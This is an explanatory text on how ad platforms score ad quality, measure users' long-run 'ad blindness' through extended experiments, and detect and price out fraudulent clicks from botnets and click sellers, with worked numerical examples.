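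To score an ad for a new search, the system combines what it has learned about the advertiser's web address, the keyword and the words of the query. An advertiser with a bad record therefore can't escape it just by rewriting the ad, though a new web address might help. The system changes the odds for an address, keyword or query word only when there is enough data to rule out chance at a chosen level of confidence. The method also repeats the raters' mistakes. If they give a well-designed scam good grades, the model learns to treat the behavior of its victims as a sign of quality.

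The 2010 patent describes two ways to use the estimate in the ranking. One multiplies the bid by the CTR and by the probability that the ad is good. The other multiplies the bid by the CTR, then adds a bonus for good ads and subtracts a penalty for bad ones. The table applies both to the two advertisers from the last section, using the share of clicks that satisfy the user as the quality estimate. B bids $1.00 and satisfies 40 of its 50 visitors per thousand showings. A bids $2.00 and satisfies 16 of 20 with its honest headline. The misleading headline brings A another 40 visitors, all of whom leave disappointed. Scores are in dollars per thousand showings and leave out the bonus for good ads.

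| Ad | Bid × clicks | Multiplied by share satisfied | Less $0.50 per disappointed visitor | Less $2.50 per disappointed visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 40 | 32 | 38 | 30 |
| A, misleading | 120 | 32 | 98 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45 | 25 |

Multiplying by quality stops the misleading headline from helping A's ranking, since A scores 32 with or without it. If A does hold the place, the extra clicks add nothing to its bill under the ordinary rule. But if the platform sets prices from the quality-adjusted score, A's price per click stays the same and its bill triples with its clicks.

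Bait lowers an ad's score only if the cost subtracted for each disappointed visitor exceeds the bid. Each such visitor adds $2.00 to A's score through the bid, so subtracting 50 cents leaves the misleading ad far ahead. The size of the allowance for poor ads in Google's own ranking therefore matters a good deal. Wright and colleagues propose estimating the cost from how seeing a bad ad changes users' later clicking.

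The patent also describes switching ads off when a combined score is too low. The choice of score matters here too, because a minimum for CTR times the probability of being good would remove an ad that few people click but that satisfies everyone who does, which is one of the kinds of ad the patent was meant to save. A maximum for CTR times the probability of being bad would keep that ad and remove ads that get many clicks but disappoint the people who click.

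### What became of Google's Quality Score

The Quality Score was at first just the predicted click-through rate (pCTR), and began to include the landing page in December 2005. In 2013 Google rebuilt the score it reports to advertisers around three components, which are still in use in 2026, according to Google's *About Quality Score for search campaigns*. Expected CTR is how likely the ad is to be clicked, ad relevance is how closely the ad matches the intent of the search, and landing page experience is how relevant and useful the page is to people who click. Google grades each component as below average, average or above average, and combines them into a number from 1 to 10 for each keyword.

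The grades compare an advertiser with others whose ads appeared for exactly the same search in the past 90 days. If every advertiser on a keyword uses bait, an ad with bait can get an average grade on all three.

Google describes the 1-to-10 number as a diagnostic tool and doesn't use it in the auction. It calculates separate quality values for each search. Google's *About Ad Rank* explains that these can include the same three components, but the ranking also depends on the user's location, device and exact words, and on any extra links or phone numbers attached to the ad. In Google's simplified example, an ad needs a ranking score of at least 0 to appear anywhere on the page and at least 40 to appear above the ordinary results. Because the reported number is calculated separately, it could improve without the advertiser doing better in a particular auction, and vice versa.

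Google's *About ad quality* states that neither the bid nor the conversions an advertiser reports (purchases, sign-ups and other actions it wants after the click) affect the assessment of quality, although both inputs were on the old patent list. Excluding reported conversions makes sense as a defense, because a dishonest advertiser could report sales that never happened.

CTR remains one of the three components of Quality Score, and Google acknowledges that raising it can work against the advertiser's interests. Google's *5 ways to use Quality Score to improve your performance* gives the example of a luxury shoe seller who considers offering a free bow tie. The offer may attract more clicks than a line about craftsmanship but fewer loyal customers. Google recommends looking for a balance and advises advertisers not to treat Quality Score as "a score to be optimized".

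### Meta's quality term

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adds quality to an ad's score instead of multiplying by it. Its help pages for advertisers define an ad's total value as the bid times the estimated action rate, plus ad quality. The estimated action rate is the estimated chance that a user will do what the advertiser is paying for, such as clicking or signing up. Ad quality draws on feedback from people who view or hide the ad and on Meta's assessment of its content.

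Meta penalizes ads that withhold the fact people need to decide whether to click, ads that use sensational language to exaggerate what's on the landing page, and ads that use engagement bait, which asks people to like, share or comment to make the ad look popular. Meta can check for all three before anyone clicks, so it can penalize new ads. But an advertiser can keep rephrasing a headline until it passes.

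A penalty deters advertisers only if it is large enough, and Meta doesn't publish the size of its penalties. Suppose an advertiser bids $10 per sign-up and the estimated action rate is 0.2%, so the first part of the score is 2 cents. If a sensational headline doubles the rate, it adds 2 cents, and the quality term must fall by more than that for the headline to lower the total score. A fixed deduction also matters less to advertisers who bid more, since one cent is half of a 2-cent score but a tenth of a 10-cent score. Advertisers who pay for clicks have the most to gain from a misleading headline, because one that doubles clicks may do little to increase purchases.

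### How much to tell advertisers

Each added signal made it harder for advertisers to work out why an ad had done badly. They can check a CTR, but they can't tell from a "below average" rating for landing page experience whether the fault is the wording, the loading speed or something else. By July 2007 marketers were reading Google's patent filings for clues. Search Engine Roundtable's *Details of Google AdWords Quality Score Via Patent Applications* (2007) passed on a list of 44 factors that "might be used", with no way to tell which ones were.

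Google warns that an advertiser with low-quality ads may pay close to its maximum bid even when there is little competition. The advertiser can't tell whether the price is high because its page is bad or because the platform wants more revenue. The second explanation is plausible, since Google has used squashing to raise prices.

Secrecy helps because a published formula shows advertisers how to cheat. The Yahoo algorithm could find the smallest change that would reverse the model's decision because it had access to the model. An advertiser who knew that the cutoff for a long click was five seconds would know how long to make the countdown. But secrecy protects the platform only partly. An advertiser can try a hundred versions of a page and see which ones get better positions at lower prices, and those with the most to gain from cheating will put in the most effort. Honest small advertisers,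 who can't afford to test that many versions, may be left not knowing how the formula works.

A reasonable compromise is to explain what each signal is meant to measure, tell advertisers which part of their ad did badly and why, and keep the weights and cutoffs private. Google's three grades do part of this, though they give few reasons. The platform could also let an outside auditor check that the hidden values reflect quality, not revenue, which would address the complaint about prices without helping cheats.

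### Choosing signals and noticing when one is gamed

The right signal depends on the kind of bad ad. Quick returns to the search page work well for exposing false promises, which users notice within seconds. Hides are better for offensive or irritating ads, including those that people never click. Ratings can reveal a mismatch between an ad and its page even when too few people have clicked to show a pattern. None of these signals will detect a subscription charge that appears a month later.

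Signals from the platform's own records are usually safer than those the advertiser controls, although the advertiser can still influence them by choosing the audience. The platform records searches and hides on its own site, whereas the advertiser designs the page where dwell time accumulates and can report any number of sales. If two signals are equally informative, the platform should prefer the one that is easier to satisfy with a good page than to fake.

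Gaming tends to leave traces in the data. If advertisers are aiming at a five-second cutoff, many visits will last six or seven seconds and oddly few will last just under five. If they are padding their pages, dwell time will rise but users will search again as often as before. When an ad's hide rate falls suddenly, it is worth checking whether the ad has changed or only its audience.

A more general test mixes the ads whose scores have risen most with ads whose scores haven't changed. Raters grade them all without knowing which is which, using pages fetched in a way the advertiser can't recognize. If the ads with rising scores get worse grades, advertisers have probably learned to raise the signal without improving the ad. Sculley and colleagues found that bounce rates agreed with ratings, but the platform should recheck this with the same test once bounce rate affects the ranking, because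 advertisers then have a reason to manipulate it. The platform should keep the test grades out of the ranking and the training data for its quality model, so that advertisers gain nothing by gaming the test.

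## Measuring the long-run effect on users

A misleading ad loses its place only if the platform lowers the ad's score enough for each visitor the ad disappoints, and the signals in the last section don't show how much is enough. Part of the harm appears months later, when people who have followed too many bad ads stop clicking on good ones too. Google's researchers call this learned tendency to ignore ads "ads blindness", and the opposite, a growing willingness to click after seeing good ads, "sightedness". Platforms' usual experiments are too short to measure either.

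### Why a short test favors more ads

Platforms try out most changes with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two groups, shows one the current version (A) and the other the changed version (B), and compares their clicks and revenue. The tests that decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with participants from seven large platforms.

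*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) breaks a platform's revenue into four factors: visits × ads shown per visit × clicks per ad shown × price per click. Raising the ad load, the number of ads per page or visit, increases ads shown per visit the same day. Over time, the other three factors may fall, because users may click less and visit less often, and advertisers may leave if their ads stop working. Extra ads are also likely to be worse than those already on the page, since the platform must take them from further down its ranking. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about Google's research, says users gradually pay less attention to ads because of this drop in quality.

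Suppose an extra ad immediately raises revenue per search by 8%, but users who see the fuller page every day gradually become 10% less likely to click on ads. Revenue eventually ends up 2.8% lower than before the change, since 1.08 × 0.90 = 0.972. If about a fifth of the drop in clicking appears in the first two weeks, a two-week test ends with revenue up about 6%, and the platform launches the change. A short test also makes misleading headlines look good, because they bring in extra clicks immediately and make users distrust ads only later.

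### Separating what users learn from everything else

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, explains why running a test for longer wasn't enough to measure the long-run effect on users at Google. The immediate effect of a change is often much larger than the effect of what users learn, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the ad system, so even a small shift in it can hide the learning. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for these shifts with statistics, so they changed the design of the experiment.

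In Google's design, both groups first see the same ads, version A, to check whether the groups already differ. One group then sees version B for several months while the other stays on A. Finally, both groups see the same ads again, in a stage Google calls the post-period. If one group now clicks less than the other, the difference must come from the ads they saw earlier, because both groups are now seeing the same ones.

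The post-period can measure what users learned only after the treatment ends. To track the learning as it happens, Google added another group that also gets B but has different members every day. They come from a large pool of users who get A on almost all other days. On any given day, this group and the fixed treatment group see the same version, but only the fixed group has had time to get used to it. The table illustrates the comparison with invented click rates for a version B that has more ads.

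| Group | Version today | Version in earlier months | Ad clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 9.6 |
| Redrawn daily | B | A | 10.0 |
| Fixed treatment | B | B | 9.0 |

Among users who aren't used to it, B raises clicks from 9.6 to 10.0, an immediate gain of about 4%. Users in the fixed group, who have had B for months, click 10% less than users new to B, or 9.0 clicks. This gap is the learned effect. Comparing only the fixed group with the control would show a fall of about 6%, which combines the immediate and learned effects.

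Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Somebody who clears their cookies drops out of the fixed group, and somebody who searches on both a phone and a laptop may get B on only one. Both problems probably make the measured learning smaller than the real learning. People who keep their cookies for months may also differ from other users. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because ad quality predicted what users learned, and there is no obvious reason why ad quality would predict a bias in cookies. They also checked that stronger treatments had stronger effects.

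### Learning curves and a model built on very few studies

Google followed 10 changes to its ad load and ranking this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve fitted reasonably well, with the learned change after t weeks at about L × (1 − e^(−t/τ)), where L is the eventual change and τ sets how fast users approach it. The same τ fitted all 10 changes, so engineers can estimate L before users reach it.

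In the earlier example, a τ of eight weeks would mean that 22% of the loss appears within two weeks and 78% within twelve. Even at twelve weeks, revenue would be down by only 0.4%, which looks harmless, but it would eventually be down by 2.8%.

Each of Google's studies took about three months, too slow for a company that tests changes constantly, so the researchers built a model to predict the long-run change in clicking from measurements available within days. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that blindness and sightedness depend on the quality of the ads users have already seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and landing page quality.

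Each long study supplied only one data point, so Google had very little data for fitting this model. The usual check is to hold back some of the studies, fit the model to the rest, and test how well it predicts those held back. But several studies had tested similar changes, and a model fitted to one of them can easily predict another. Hohnhold and colleagues recommend holding back similar studies together and choosing simple models that people can interpret.

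The model did not cover changes to the page's appearance, which the researchers found much harder to predict. Google's 2019 presentation on the ad auction also limits the claim to cases where the short-term measurements change only slightly, so a large redesign still needs its own long study.

Google then used the predictions as an objective in tuning the ad system, which turned relevance and landing-page scores into targets. Advertisers and Google's own engineers could raise these scores without making users happier. Occasional long studies can reveal when this happens, because users would later click less than predicted.

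### The 2011 ranking change and fewer ads on phones

In 2011 Google changed its ranking function to include the long-term effect of showing each ad, with more weight on whether users were satisfied after clicking. This was probably the update advertisers saw that October, when *Google AdWords Quality Score Boosts Landing Page Factor* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2011) reported that Google was giving more weight to relevance and landing-page quality. Search Engine Roundtable had seen few complaints, but the rollout wasn't finished.

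The long studies also found strong ad blindness among smartphone users. Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They don't publish the revenue figures, and Google has an obvious interest in reporting that treating its users well was profitable.

A case in Google's 2019 presentation supports them, and the presentation carries more weight because Google wrote it for its own staff. A set of changes called Melting Pot raised the minimum prices for ads, which sharply reduced the number of ads. Revenue per thousand searches fell a lot at first and recovered after several weeks, while total revenue recovered after several months. Users also searched about 0.4% more. Some of the recovery may have come from advertisers raising their bids to meet the new minimums, rather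 than from users regaining their trust in ads.

### Subtracting blindness in the auction

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives the ranking formula that resulted, in its findings on Google's auction:

LTV = bid × pCTR − β

LTV stands for long-term value. The last term, β (beta, for blindness), is meant to approximate the ad's effect on future engagement with ads. The winner still pays just enough to match the runner-up, but its price per click is now the sum of the runner-up's LTV and the winner's own β, divided by the winner's predicted click-through rate.

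The two advertisers from earlier sections illustrate the effect of β. Per thousand showings, B disappoints 10 of its 50 visitors, while A disappoints 4 of 20 with its honest headline and 44 of 60 with the misleading one. If the platform expects to earn $240 from each user's future ad clicks, and one disappointing ad makes a user 1% less likely to click on later ones, each disappointed visitor costs the platform $2.40. All amounts in the table are per thousand showings.

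| Ad | Bid × clicks | β | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | $40.00 | $9.60 | $30.40 |
| A, misleading | $120.00 | $105.60 | $14.40 |
| B | $50.00 | $24.00 | $26.00 |

The misleading ad wins easily without β, but adding β makes B the winner, and B pays ($14.40 + $24.00) ÷ 50, or about $0.77 a click. A would do better to go back to its honest headline, which now beats B at $1.78 a click. Even with β, the misleading ad still appears on a search where A has no competitors, because the ad's LTV is above zero. A then pays $105.60 ÷ 60, or $1.76 a click.

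The result depends on how much less likely a disappointing ad makes users to click in future. If the reduction were only 0.5%, the misleading ad would win again, scoring $67.20 to B's $38.00. The two ads tie at a reduction of about 0.86%. A platform needs the long studies because it can't guess an effect this small.

*User Response in Ad Auctions* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for a term like β. In its model, each ad changes the user's willingness to click in the next round, and the platform wants to maximize its total future revenue, with later revenue counting somewhat less. The paper proves that the best auction is the standard revenue-maximizing one with a correction for each ad's effect on later revenue. An ad that looks relevant but turns out to be malware gets a large deduction, and an ad that leaves users more willing to click gets a bonus. The proof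 assumes that the platform knows each ad's effect on the user or can learn it from samples.

In practice, according to the 2019 presentation, Google's engineers adjust the terms by hand, search for better settings in simulations, and use long experiments to confirm that long-term revenue rises. They don't derive β for each ad from a user's future value. The presentation also describes how the minimum prices that β creates both protect users and set prices, two purposes that can't be separated. If the platform doubled every β, B's price on a search without competitors would double from $0.48 to $0.96, whether or not users benefited. To find out whether an increase in β protects users, the platform can repeat the experiment with the fixed and daily groups. If users who have had the higher β for months don't click more readily, the increase has mainly raised prices.

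### Pandora, LinkedIn and an app store

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much longer experiment, which Pandora ran on almost 35 million listeners for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got different combinations of three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Another 10% of listeners kept the usual schedule. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, and the experiment covered only the mobile apps, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

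On Pandora, one more ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.1%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and a one-month test would have shown about a third of it. About 40% of the lost listening came from people who had stopped using Pandora altogether by the final month of the experiment. An average over active listeners would leave these people out.

Even so, the long-run loss of listening was too small to cancel out the extra ads. The control group heard about 3.6 ads an hour, so one more ad an hour is an increase of about 28%. With the drop in listening, Pandora would still play roughly 25% more ads in total. More ads also led some listeners to buy the ad-free version for $4.99 a month. Hohnhold and colleagues call the idea that more ads mean more money misguided in the long run, but whether it is depends on how strongly users react and how many ads they already get.

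LinkedIn used Google's method to test different spacings between the ads in its mobile feed for about three months. Each fixed group had about a million members. The comparison came from a pool of about 50 million members, each of whom got the test spacing only 0.42% of the time. More ads reduced clicks per ad and activity in the feed. The effect of what members learned over three months was much smaller than their immediate reaction, but Yan and colleagues found that most of the long-run effects were still growing when they wrote.

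Daily LinkedIn users settled into new habits quickly, while less active members changed more slowly but eventually changed more. We would expect this if people learn from each visit, since someone who opens the app once a month sees the new spacing only three times in three months. A three-month study is probably too short for occasional users, and the Pandora results suggest the same.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than five million users of an Android app store saw between one and six ads per search. Extra ads raised revenue by up to 43%, but reduced total conversions from search by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. Nearly all the benefit came from searches where ads convert well. On other searches, an extra ad added little revenue or reduced it, so showing the same number of ads on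 every search wastes users' attention.

### Quality and retention in content feeds

Feeds of unpaid posts have a similar problem, because the posts that get the most clicks are often low quality. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants generally believed that ranking posts partly by quality keeps more users coming back in the long run.

Facebook removed many of the quality terms from its ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. The terms against clickbait and against pages stuffed with ads mattered most. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos but kept a randomly chosen holdout group of users out of the change. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen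 above the holdout group's.

In both cases, a test of less than a month would have made the worse feed look better. But these are only two examples, from a leaked document and from books, and platforms are more likely to talk about quality measures that succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues claim only that such measures often increase retention.

### What later clicks leave out

Google's 2019 presentation describes user learning as a measure of quality that comes directly from users, without proxies such as visit length or human ratings. But user learning is measured through later clicks, which are also a proxy. A user who never finds out that a product was overpriced keeps clicking, as does one who blames the seller instead of the search engine. Retention is also a weak signal when users have few alternatives. By 2020 Google handled nearly 90% of U.S. searches, according to the district court,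 so many people who disliked its ads probably kept searching there.

Platforms can also use long experiments to learn how much they can safely charge. In 2017 Google sharply raised the price of the extra links and text in ads for 15% of advertisers. After six weeks, half of the initial revenue gain remained, and advertisers weren't giving up the extras in notable numbers.

Facebook's no-ads group allows a more direct look at welfare. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned some new accounts to see almost no ads, and by 2022 these accounts made up 0.5% of all users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual. Each person chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in exchange for a sum between $5 and $100, and the researchers carried out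 a random 2% of the choices.

The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. The difference was well within the margin of error, and the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about $3.18. Yet people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may lead people away from the site, and conclude that time spent is a poor guide to how ads affect welfare. They also cite a search-engine experiment by Sahni and Zhang, in which users who saw 17% fewer ads were less satisfied than those who saw more.

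The Facebook result is reassuring about the typical user, but the survey reached only people who had used Facebook in the past 30 days, so it left out anyone whom ads had driven away. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

Medians and average clicks are also poor measures of rare, severe harm. Suppose a scam ad takes $1,000 from one user in 10,000. Each of Pandora's test groups had 1.8 million users, so a group that size would include 180 victims, who would lose $180,000 in total. If all of them stopped clicking on ads forever, average clicking would fall by 0.01%. Pandora's estimate of the effect of one more ad per hour had a margin of error of 0.23 percentage points, more than 20 times as large. Even a perfectly measured β would be too low, because it includes only the platform's own loss, which is at most $240 for a victim who lost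 $1,000. Platforms need other ways to find these ads, such as fraud reports.

These experiments also miss how advertisers respond. If only 1% of users see a new ranking rule, an advertiser hardly notices it and has no reason to change its ads. Once the rule applies to everyone, advertisers will look for ways around it. A platform should therefore keep a small group on the old rule after launch and check whether the benefit lasts.

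### When a team can afford a long study

The number of clicks mostly determines whether a long study is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an experiment needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. If clicks are independent, detecting a 1% change in clicking takes about 160,000 ad clicks in each group, or a month of data from 80,000 users who each click on two ads. A few heavy clickers can make the data noisier, so it is safer to plan for several times as many clicks. With only 5,000 users in each group, a month of data at the same click rate could reveal only changes of about 4% or more.

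Such a study costs a large platform little. If a version with fewer ads earns 8% less from 1% of users, the platform gives up 0.08% of its revenue while the study runs. The organizational work is harder, since engineers have to keep the same users in the same groups for months while the rest of the site changes.

A team that can run only one long study should probably keep a permanent holdout group on the old ad settings. Comparing this group with other users measures the combined effect of all later changes, but doesn't show which changes caused it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) offers a method that needs only an ordinary A/B test. It compares the gap between the two groups late in the test with the gap at the start, and attributes the change to user learning. This works only if the gap would have stayed the same without learning, which Google's researchers found they could not assume. Daily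 users can also give an early indication of the long-run effect, as they did at LinkedIn, but they may understate the eventual change among everyone else.

A team with too few users for these methods can still calculate how much user learning would cancel the gain in revenue. If an extra ad raises revenue by 8%, a 7.4% fall in clicking cancels the gain. If clicking is already down 2.5% after a month and the loss triples, as the loss in listening did at Pandora, the ad no longer increases revenue. The team could then drop the ad, or keep it only on searches where ads convert well.

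## Filtering fake clicks

Click predictors, quality signals and long experiments all rely on records of what users did, and some of that recorded activity is fake. Invalid traffic is clicks or views that come from bots, paid clickers or trickery rather than from interested people. It costs advertisers money and corrupts the data that platforms use to decide which ads and websites are good.

### How people make fake clicks and get paid

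Website owners who earn a share of each click, and advertisers who want to use up a competitor's budget, can click on ads themselves or hire others to do it. Owners can also buy visits from a traffic seller, or lay out their pages so that visitors click an ad by accident. An owner who is paid each time an ad is shown can stack several ads on top of one another and collect for all of them, though only the top one is visible. Tuzhilin assessed Google's defenses as an expert for a lawsuit over click fraud, and reported in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* that in 2006 most invalid clicks on the ordinary websites that carried Google's ads came from small self-service members such as bloggers.

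Large operations use botnets, networks of home computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. *Understanding Fraudulent Activities in Online Ad Exchanges* (Stone-Gross, Stevens and colleagues, 2011) draws on the records of one botnet, obtained after a hosting company shut down the server that controlled it. The operators built websites from stolen articles, signed them up to show ads, and received an identification number that the ad exchange (a marketplace where ad networks trade ad space) used to pay them. The malware then loaded ads under that number in an invisible frame on each infected computer. It gave the exchange a false address for the page that supposedly carried the ad, often that of a legitimate website, so the infected computers never had to visit the operators' own sites.

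Between mid-February and May 2010, about 530,000 infected computers produced almost 1.5 billion ad showings and 14 million clicks. Using one ad network's average prices, Stone-Gross and colleagues estimate that the operators may have earned $124,000 from the showings and $255,000 from the clicks. That is about 70 cents per computer, so the scheme could have become unprofitable if infecting computers or avoiding detection had cost even a little more.

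### Filters before billing

A platform would ideally charge only for clicks by people who might buy, but it can't observe intentions, and the same action can be innocent or not. When someone clicks an ad twice within a quarter of a second, the second click is a habit from desktop software and gives the platform no new information, whereas someone who clicks again ten seconds later may be comparing shops and want another look. Tuzhilin concluded that no procedure could identify all invalid clicks and only those, so platforms have to define invalid clicks by the methods they use to detect them.

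One way to filter fake clicks is to write rules, such as "ignore the second click of a double-click". Another is to look for unusual behavior, such as a person clicking on an ad 100 times in a week when four is usual. A third is to train a statistical model on past clicks known to be valid or invalid, but this requires a reliable set of examples. In 2006 Google relied mainly on the first two methods. Its engineers doubted that they could collect an unbiased set of examples, but Tuzhilin thought they could.

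Google's filters ran soon after each click and removed invalid clicks from the advertiser's bill. Google had three filters when it began selling clicks through AdWords in February 2002, and it added no more until the summer of 2003. Every filter examined every click, but when several filters caught the same click, Google credited only the first in a fixed order. Engineers studied the invalid clicks that later checks had found and adjusted the filters to catch similar ones.

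Most of the filters were surprisingly simple. Tuzhilin hypothesized that this was because a few crude kinds of attack produced most of the invalid clicks, while sophisticated attacks were varied but rare. This would also explain why one new filter added so little. Other filters had already caught all but 2% to 3% of the clicks it could detect. But a large overlap is weak evidence that the filters worked well together, because filters that all target the same crude attacks will all miss the same sophisticated ones.

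The filters did not use conversions. A purchase is good evidence that a click was genuine, but many advertisers didn't share conversion data, and most conversions came too late for a filter that had to decide quickly.

### Later review and refunds

With more time, Google could look for patterns across many clicks. Automatic alerts, which began in late 2005, could use stricter thresholds than the filters because they only prompted a person to investigate. One alert caught an attack that the filters had missed, which was loosely coordinated and targeted an advertiser from many internet addresses. Another system warned or expelled suspicious websites and passed unclear cases to investigators.

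When Google expelled a website, it refunded advertisers for all the clicks from that site over a certain period, including valid ones. When investigators couldn't tell whether the clicks in an advertiser's complaint were valid, the advertiser got a refund. Refunds let a platform tolerate some mistakes in its filters, but they don't restore the customers an advertiser lost while fake clicks had used up its budget.

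The platform also loses revenue whenever it tightens a filter. Tuzhilin found that engineers set the thresholds without input from Google's finance or business staff. The one important exception was the policy of charging for both clicks of a double-click, which Google kept until March 2005. Management discussed the financial effect before changing the policy, and the change cost Google a "noticeable" amount of revenue. Tuzhilin could not see why the change had taken so long, since Google had ignored third and later clicks from the beginning.

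Tuzhilin judged Google's efforts reasonable, but wrote that the evidence would not satisfy him as a scientist. Google didn't know its filters' error rates because it had no sample of clicks that it knew to be valid or invalid. Instead, it pointed out that complaints had risen sharply since late 2004 while the number of refunds had barely changed. This could mean that the filters had improved, that advertisers had become more suspicious, or that Google had become less willing to give refunds. Tuzhilin ruled out the last explanation after watching the investigators work, but Google had chosen which data and demonstrations to show him.

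### Should the rules be secret?

Google told advertisers how many invalid clicks it had found each day, but not which clicks they were. Tuzhilin accepted the argument that click sellers could use such details to work out the rules and commit fraud on a massive scale. He also recognized that secrecy kept advertisers from checking their bills, because they didn't know what counted as a valid click.

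Secrecy protected the rules less than this argument assumes. Researchers later imitated twenty kinds of attack, including botnets, scripts and websites that pay people to click. *Measuring, fingerprinting and catching click-spam in ad networks* reports that no ad network they tested stopped all of them, even though the attacks should have been easy to detect. The tests also revealed some of the networks' hidden rules. Click sellers can run the same tests, so secrecy is a poor reason for a platform to avoid testing its own filters with known fake clicks.

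### Paying less for traffic that rarely converts

A platform can make fake clicks less profitable without identifying them, by lowering the price of clicks from websites whose visitors rarely buy. Suppose a website sends an advertiser 100 real visitors at 40 cents each, and two of them buy something. The website's owner then adds 100 bot clicks. Purchases fall from 2% of clicks to 1%, so the platform halves the price to 20 cents. The 200 clicks cost the advertiser $40, the same as the 100 real ones, so the owner gains nothing from the bots.

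The platform can do this even if it learns about purchases weeks later, because it sets a price for the whole website rather than judging each click. But the website's owner keeps the extra income until the platform lowers the price, and can then close the site and open another. An owner can also fake conversions, which is easy if a conversion only means filling in a form. Honest websites lose money too if their readers seldom buy, and a rival can lower a site's price by sending bots to it.

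### Decoy ads

Ad networks can also test a website by occasionally showing an ad that no interested person would click. Stone-Gross and colleagues describe these "bluff ads" as little more than a picture, with no text to attract attention. People will still click on a few by accident, but the click-through rate should be much lower than for ordinary ads. If it isn't, whoever is clicking probably doesn't care what the ad is.

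The websites in Stone-Gross and colleagues' data had an average click-through rate of 0.56%, so 10,000 showings of an ordinary ad would produce 56 clicks. If five of these are accidental, a decoy ad should get about five clicks in 10,000 showings. The botnet clicked on 0.95% of ads, so if it chose them regardless of content, it would click on the decoy 95 times.

Smaller amounts of fraud are harder to spot. If a website adds six fake clicks to its 56 real ones, the decoy gets about 11 clicks. About one honest website in 70 would get at least that many by chance, so a network with thousands of websites should respond to such a result by collecting more data rather than expelling the owner. Fraudsters can also adapt. A hired clicker can recognize a blank-looking ad, and a bot can skip ads without text, so the network has to vary its decoys. The network also gives up the revenue from the space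 the decoys fill.

Stone-Gross and colleagues also tried a seemingly more direct test, but it failed. They sent automated browsers to the pages that had supposedly shown each ad, to check whether the pages contained the ID number of the website that was paid. After several months, 79.2% of the pages contained no such number, far too many for all the sites to be frauds. Many sites had chosen a different ad exchange for the researchers' browsers because of the browsers' location.

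### Websites that share the same visitors

Some fraud is visible only across many websites. *Using Co-Visitation Networks For Detecting Large Scale Online Display Advertising Exchange Fraud* (Stitelman, Perlich and colleagues, 2013) describes how the advertising company Media6Degrees discovered this. The company trained models that used the websites people had visited to predict who would become a customer. Within about two weeks, a measure of the models' performance more than doubled.

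The improvement was false because the models were predicting bots, which behave much more regularly than people and so are easier to predict. Visits to obscure new websites on unrelated subjects had begun to predict customers for cars, banks and mobile phones. Some of these visits came from browsers that recorded over 30,000 visits a day, about one every three seconds. The operators were apparently also sending these browsers to pages that advertisers counted as signs of interest, such as a shop's store locator.

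To find the websites responsible, Stitelman and colleagues drew a network in which site X links to site Y if at least half of X's visitors also visited Y in the same period. Using a share of X's visitors keeps popular sites from appearing connected to everything. *The New York Times* linked only to YouTube, which 55% of its visitors also visited. An obscure hip-hop site linked to 167 websites, including sites about women's health, allergies and futons.

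The company flagged any website with more than five such neighbors. Its advertising staff chose this cutoff from experience, and two statistical methods gave almost the same number. In a sample of 56 reputable websites, only three had more than five neighbors, and those neighbors had the same owner or similar content. By early 2012 about 1,500 websites exceeded the cutoff, and their average number of neighbors later reached 150.

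Fraudsters kept opening new websites that the company hadn't yet flagged, so it added a "penalty box". If a browser visited a flagged site, the company ignored everything that browser did and showed it no ads until it had stayed away from flagged sites for a period such as ten minutes. This catches new sites when the same browsers also visit flagged ones. The penalty is temporary because a real person may also be using the infected computer.

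An operator can avoid the 50% cutoff by sending each website a different random 40% of its browsers. Any two sites would share only about 40% of their visitors. But each site would get 60% fewer visitors, so the operator would have to give up income or infect more computers.

### Prices that cancel a fake click

*Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates*, a 2005 paper from Microsoft's research labs by Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, points out that a fake click costs the advertiser money now but also raises the ad's estimated CTR, which makes later clicks cheaper. It proves that if the platform estimates CTR from the number of showings between clicks, the two effects cancel, on average and over many showings.

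In the simplest version, an ad's estimated click-through rate (CTR) is one divided by the number of showings since its last click. Suppose ad B wins the place and the runner-up's score is 4 cents per showing. For each click, B pays the runner-up's score divided by B's estimated CTR, or 4 cents for every showing since the last click. If users click on every 20th showing, each click costs 80 cents, and the three clicks in 60 showings cost $2.40. Now suppose a rival loads the page and clicks once, halfway between the first and second real clicks.

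| Click | Showings since the last click | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First real click | 20 | $0.80 |
| Fake click | 11 | $0.44 |
| Second real click | 10 | $0.40 |
| Third real click | 20 | $0.80 |
| Total | 61 | $2.44 |

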